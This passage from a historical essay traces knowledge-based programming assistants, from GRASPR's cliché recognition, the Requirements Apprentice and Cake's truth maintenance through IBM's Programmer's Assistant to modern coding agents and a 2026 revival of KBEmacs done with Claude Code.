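Because the order is fixed, the parser never looks for the parts of a cliché that come after a missing one, so it can miss code that is almost right. Finding every near miss means trying the parts in any order. For a cliché with *k* parts, all present once in the program, this creates at least 2^*k* matches instead of *k*, so ten parts create at least 1,024 instead of 10. Near misses are important for an assistant because buggy code is often a cliché with one part wrong, as in the hash-table conversation of 1976.

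Wills also proved that recognising flow graphs is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Such a method would also give polynomial-time methods for many other hard problems. The proof starts from another problem known to be NP-complete, parsing strings with a grammar that ignores the order of the symbols. Wills turns each symbol into a separate node, so any program that could recognise the resulting graphs could also parse the strings.

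The graphs in this proof have no edges, whereas real programs have data flow, which rules out most wrong matches. Real programs also have many types of operations, and the parts of a cliché often have to run under the same conditions. Wills credits these three constraints with keeping the search manageable in the two simulators. The proof therefore rules out any easy guarantee of speed, but it does not show that recognition is slow on ordinary code.

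A more immediate obstacle was that GRASPR could not follow changes that a program makes to data in place, which are difficult for plans in general. Wills rewrote both simulators by hand so that they made altered copies instead, and then updated everything that referred to the old versions. GRASPR therefore never recognised the simulators in their original form. Wills thought that software could do much of this rewriting, but she still listed the problem as unsolved in her later paper.

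In *Flexible Control for Program Recognition*, Wills designed GRASPR to take advice from a person or another tool, since she did not expect it to cope with large programs alone. A programmer who knew what part of a program was for could tell GRASPR which clichés to look for there. GRASPR could put off less promising matches and return to them later, so a bad suggestion would not permanently hide a cliché. It could also prompt the programmer with a question when it found a suspicious pattern, such as code that repeatedly looks up records in a table by number.

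This is a sensible way to reduce the computation that searching requires, and it suits a project intended to have people and machines share the work. But the methods for producing such advice did not yet exist. When Wills reached a limit that called for advice, she changed the test program by hand to avoid the limit. The experiments show where help would be useful, but not how much a programmer would have to give or whether giving it would take less time than reading the code.

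## The case for an assistant, and how it has fared

KBEmacs and GRASPR both needed an expert user. Rich and Waters thought any general-purpose system would need one. In their 1992 survey, they defended this view by criticising the assumptions behind the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming, in which an end user makes a brief request and gets back a finished program.

### Why they gave up full automation

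Rich and Waters began their case with the need for knowledge of the user's field. Suppose a large company needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a short, vague request. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement, which states in accounting terms what the system must do. A systems analyst who understands both fields turns that into a specification in programming terms, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never has to deal with someone who knows nothing about accounting. People can be brief only when the listener knows enough to understand their words and fill in what they leave out, so a program that took the manager's request directly would need an expert's knowledge of accounting.

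A program that served every field would have to be an expert in all of them. Rich and Waters saw no sign that artificial intelligence was close to this. They called it a "pragmatic impossibility" for one system to serve end users, work in every field and need no human help.

They also denied that a requirement could ever be complete. Their example is a cash machine, where a customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and receives the money. That description is easy to give, but it leaves out what each screen looks like, how the bank protects its stored passwords from fraud by its own staff, how quickly the machine must respond, and what it should do about a tampered card. A complete requirement would also list every possible error in the customer's input, the machine, the bank's computer and the communication lines, with a response to each. The bank also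 wants efficient, readable code at a reasonable cost, and nobody can settle all the trade-offs between these in advance.

People sometimes compare requirements to legal contracts. Rich and Waters argued that contracts work only when both sides make a good-faith effort towards a common end, because a party acting in bad faith can always cheat without breaking the letter of the agreement. They wanted a programming system to act in good faith too, by making reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left unsaid instead of doing the minimum the words allow.

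Since the system has to guess, users must be able to correct it. Users also tend to start with only a vague idea of what they want, change their minds when they see a first version, and want to know if a slightly weaker requirement would allow a much faster program. Rich and Waters therefore described programming as a continual dialogue and concluded that a system must explain its assumptions.

These points about requirements and dialogue do not rule out fully automating the coding itself. A system could discuss the cash machine with the bank for weeks and then write every line alone. Rich and Waters ruled this out because the system would need expertise in every field. That was a judgement about the technology of 1992, and most of the case for an assistant depended on it.

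Rich and Waters did not expect programming to disappear. Spreadsheets let people get results without a programmer, but maintaining a complicated spreadsheet for years is much like maintaining a program. They also expected people to use most of any gain in productivity to build larger systems.

### A book or a copy of a book

The Requirements Apprentice was the group's attempt at such a dialogue, but with a systems analyst rather than the end user. Reubenstein's *Automated Acquisition of Evolving Informal Descriptions* treats it as a special case of a "Listener", a program that builds a coherent description from disorganised, incomplete and possibly contradictory statements.

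*Knowledge-Intensive Software Engineering Tools* (Rich and Waters, 1991) includes part of a session about a database for a university library. The program's clichés covered repositories, which hold items for later removal, and systems that track the state of something, but included nothing about libraries.

The analyst says that the database tracks the library. When asked what is still unclear, the program lists three issues, including that "library" is undefined and "tracks" is ambiguous. It does not require answers, because gaps are normal at this stage. The analyst then defines a library as a repository of books, and a book as a physical object with a title, an author and an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published book. The analyst adds that no two books share an ISBN.

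The operation "unshelf" records the removal of the book with a given ISBN, and "unshelf all" records the removal of every book with a given ISBN. These definitions are equivalent if only one book can have a given ISBN. The program reports a conflict because it assumes that different names mean different things unless the analyst says otherwise.

The analyst now realises that "book" has been used to mean both a novel, which an ISBN identifies, and a physical copy, which people take off the shelf. A library may own five copies of a novel, all with the same ISBN. The program found the problem and the analyst worked out its cause, which is the kind of shared work the group had in mind.

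The session is reasonably good evidence that such a tool can find a real mistake, because this one was already in the benchmark problem and the group had not planted it. But it is a single session, with clichés the group had written, and the conversation was less natural than it sounds. In their 1992 survey, Rich and Waters replaced the analyst's commands with English paraphrases. The analyst actually typed statements such as `(Define Book.Isbn :Ako Integer :Cardinality Single :Unique-Id T)`, which means that an ISBN is a whole number, that each book has one, and that no two books share it.

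### Changing earlier statements

To fix the mistake, the analyst had to change statements from several commands earlier, along with whatever the program had concluded from them. Cake, the reasoning system inside the Requirements Apprentice, made this possible through truth maintenance, which records the facts that support each conclusion. In *Seven Layers of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in Support of Software Development*, Rich and Feldman (1992) describe truth maintenance as the lowest of Cake's seven layers. The higher layers dealt with logic, equality, types, algebra, structured descriptions of objects and, at the top, the Plan Calculus.

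The analyst asks to replace "book" with "copy of book". The program shows each earlier statement that contains the word and asks whether to change it:

| Earlier statement | Change "book" to "copy of book"? |
|---|---|
| A library is a repository of books. | Yes |
| A book is a physical object with a title, an author and an ISBN. | Yes |
| An ISBN identifies one book. | No |

Several copies can now share an ISBN, so removing one copy is no longer the same as removing all of them. Cake withdraws the old statements and any conclusions that depended on them. It keeps the conclusions that still have support, such as that the database is a tracking system, so the analyst does not have to start again.

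The same records were supposed to provide explanations. When the analyst asked why the two operations were identical, the program printed the chain of deductions behind that conclusion. Rich and Waters admitted that the full chain was much too large and hard to understand to be useful. A list of the starting assumptions was slightly better, but even in this small example it had more than twenty entries. The program printed the analyst's own statements first but did not single out the one about ISBNs, which the analyst needed to reconsider. This was a serious weakness because the group's argument depended heavily on a system being able to explain its assumptions.

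Truth maintenance also required a lot of computation. The first version of Cake let a user withdraw any fact, and Rich and Feldman found the result "unbearably slow". Much of its time and memory went into allowing for the possibility that someone would withdraw a rule such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. They added a faster way to store permanent facts and had Cake automatically draw only the conclusions it could reach quickly. Responses still took anywhere from a fraction of a second to several minutes.

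The group meant to use Cake in the Design Apprentice too, but most of that system existed only on paper. In a 1986 version of the scenario, Rich and Waters imagined a programmer asking for the software that controls a small display terminal. The system replies that the only way to blank the screen also moves the cursor, which the programmer's definition of "clear" does not mention, and that it cannot determine how to report the current line. The programmer changes the definition and postpones the other problem, and the system produces two pages of Lisp with a gap for the missing part. Rich and Waters presented this exchange to show what they wanted to build, and no program had done any of it. *Supporting Reuse and Evolution in Software Design* (Tan, 1990) still called the Design Apprentice a proposed tool, and Rich and Feldman reported in 1992 that it was "only partially implemented".

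### Two later projects

Shrobe and colleagues returned to the idea in 2015, mainly as a way to record the reasons for design decisions. Programmers seldom write these down, because doing so interrupts their work and mostly helps other people later. An assistant that asked only about unusual choices might collect the reasons with less interruption.

In their demonstration, a user talks to the system and draws boxes for an imaging sensor and a disk drive. When the user connects the boxes, the system reports that the sensor produces arrays of pixels, whereas the disk accepts sequences of bytes. The user tells it to insert a converter. The system builds one from clichés for generating and accumulating values, and asks whether to read the image by rows or by columns. When the user chooses rows, the system asks why and stores the user's answer that rows are faster to read because each one occupies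 neighbouring places in memory.

The prototype came closer than KBEmacs to the conversation Rich and Shrobe had imagined in 1976, partly because ready-made speech recognition and language software was now available. But the paper describes only one simple exercise. Shrobe and colleagues also suggested that machine learning could fill part of the assistant's library by extracting common patterns from the huge collections of code on the internet.

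Language models did learn from those collections, though without producing a library that anyone could read. In *The Programmer's Assistant*, Ross, Martinez and colleagues (2023) describe testing one at IBM in a prototype they call a "conceptual successor" to the Apprentice. The prototype put a chat window beside a code editor and passed the programmer's messages to Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on source code. The 42 people who tried it had different levels of experience. They were sceptical at first, but came away impressed by the range and quality of the answers and thought the assistant could make them more productive.

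These are opinions, and the prototype could not run code, so the study does not measure how much work the assistant saved. Ross and colleagues cite two studies of Copilot, a code-completion tool that used the same model. In one, programmers built a web server 55% faster with it. In the other, most participants liked it, but it did not necessarily help them finish sooner or succeed more often. Both studies concern early models, but they provide more evidence than Waters had for his estimate of a tenfold saving.

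The IBM assistant responded only when asked, because prospective users disliked the idea of being criticized while their code was unfinished. In 1979 Rich and his colleagues had wanted their assistant to be a critic as well as a junior partner. The IBM prototype also had nothing like Cake's records. Its model, Codex, could process only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the prototype dropped the oldest exchanges from what it sent to Codex without telling the user, who could still see them. If a user reversed an early decision, Codex might have no record of what had followed from it.

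### The argument and present-day coding agents

Coding agents go further than the IBM prototype because they can run what they write. In *AI Agentic Programming* (2025), Wang, Gong and colleagues describe how an agent would handle a request for a web service that returns the ten most visited addresses in a server's log, with tests and documentation. The agent splits the task into steps, writes code to count the addresses, builds the service, and writes and runs tests. If a test fails because a line in the log is malformed, the agent adds a check for bad input and tries again, continuing until every test passes. According to Wang and colleagues, some agents in 2025 could already work on a task for hours and recover from failed steps.

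The two-sentence request is enough because the model has already learned about logs, web services and tests. Rich and Waters were therefore right that brief requests need a well-informed listener. But they thought no system could be well informed about everything. Wang and colleagues report that one model can serve many programming languages and fields, with some weakness outside the most popular languages. This finding removes the main support for the "pragmatic impossibility". The example is still a developer's request in a developer's vocabulary, so it is weaker evidence of how a manager with no technical knowledge would fare.

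People and an AI agent divided the work of reviving KBEmacs in 2026. Shrager and colleagues also revived Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961, and AI systems did most of the programming for both. Claude Code worked on KBEmacs, extended an existing interpreter to run Simon's program, and debugged that program. The two revivals took about 1,500 calls to the model and six hours of machine time, not counting the initial transcription of KBEmacs. Claude also wrote the first draft of the paper. The people chose the project, searched the archives, provided the scans and the original interpreter, gave advice about the old Lisp system, and checked the results against the historical record.

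In 1979, Rich and colleagues expected the programmer to do the difficult parts of design and implementation while the apprentice kept track of details. In the revival, the machine did much of the difficult implementation, and people mostly decided what was worth doing and whether it had worked. All of them were well placed to judge, and one had worked on KBEmacs, so the revival was not a case of end users managing alone.

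The argument about incomplete requirements has held up better, because it does not depend on how capable the machine is. The request about the server log does not specify what to do if two addresses tie for tenth place. An agent may make a sensible choice, but any tests it also writes will probably follow the same interpretation. Passing them shows that the code does what the agent took the request to mean, and only the user can say whether the agent understood it correctly. Shrager and colleagues had an unusually good check because the printout included the exact code that KBEmacs had produced in its self-test of December 1984, but the bank with the cash machine would have no such code for comparison.

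Tests replace part of the dialogue. An agent can learn from a failed test that its program crashes, without asking anyone. But if users have not yet decided what they want, the agent cannot find out from a test, and the users may need to see a first version before they can decide. Shrager and colleagues think much of the skill in using these tools is in combining instructions with tests the agent can use to check its own work. This supports Rich and Waters's prediction that people would still have to prepare, debug and maintain whatever they gave to an automatic programming system.

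Rich and Waters's predictions about technology had mixed success. In 1992 they correctly wrote that conversation in ordinary language was then far beyond the abilities of artificial intelligence, and that radical breakthroughs were unlikely within several years. In 1991 they had ruled out complete automation for the foreseeable future, but a coding agent can now turn a description of a well-defined task into a tested program. They also expected tools with large libraries of explicit knowledge to become prominent during the 1990s, but Shrobe and colleagues were still trying to build one in 2015.

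### Clichés that nobody can look up

KBEmacs had only a few dozen clichés, and the group never found a way to collect them on a large scale. Shrager and colleagues argue that language models are one answer. A model learns from an enormous amount of code and discussion of code, and they loosely describe what it learns as a vast library of implicit clichés. They do not claim that coding agents are direct technical descendants of the Apprentice. The systems have similar aims and face similar questions, but work in completely different ways.

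Shrager and colleagues see a drawback in that nobody can inspect this library. A user of KBEmacs could look up successive approximation and see its fixed code and its roles. A language model may have learned the same method from thousands of examples, but it has no entry for the method. They accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants working code, but they think it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to understand programming, because people cannot reason about knowledge that a system does not represent explicitly.

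They are right about the difference in form. But they did not examine the inside of a model, and they concede that a model must have some internal representation of the code it works on. Their argument therefore leaves open whether researchers could find something like clichés in that representation.

The older systems were also harder to inspect than this comparison suggests. Rich and Waters acknowledged that much of KBEmacs's knowledge about combining clichés was built into its procedures, so a person could find it only by reading the source code. Cake recorded its reasoning in full, but analysts could not use the record. A language model can explain code briefly and in plain English, as the IBM prototype did. However, its explanation is newly generated text that may not match the process that produced the code, whereas Cake's explanations listed the actual grounds for its conclusions.

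Explicit representations of programs may still be useful in the tools around the model. Wang and colleagues point out that compilers and debuggers hide most of their internal workings because their designers wanted to spare human users the detail. When a change breaks a program, an agent often gets only an error message and has to guess which step caused it. They suggest giving agents access to the compiler's representation of the program and a record of each transformation. Rich and Waters argued similarly in 1991 that a tool for making complex changes to programs needs explicit data flow and control flow.
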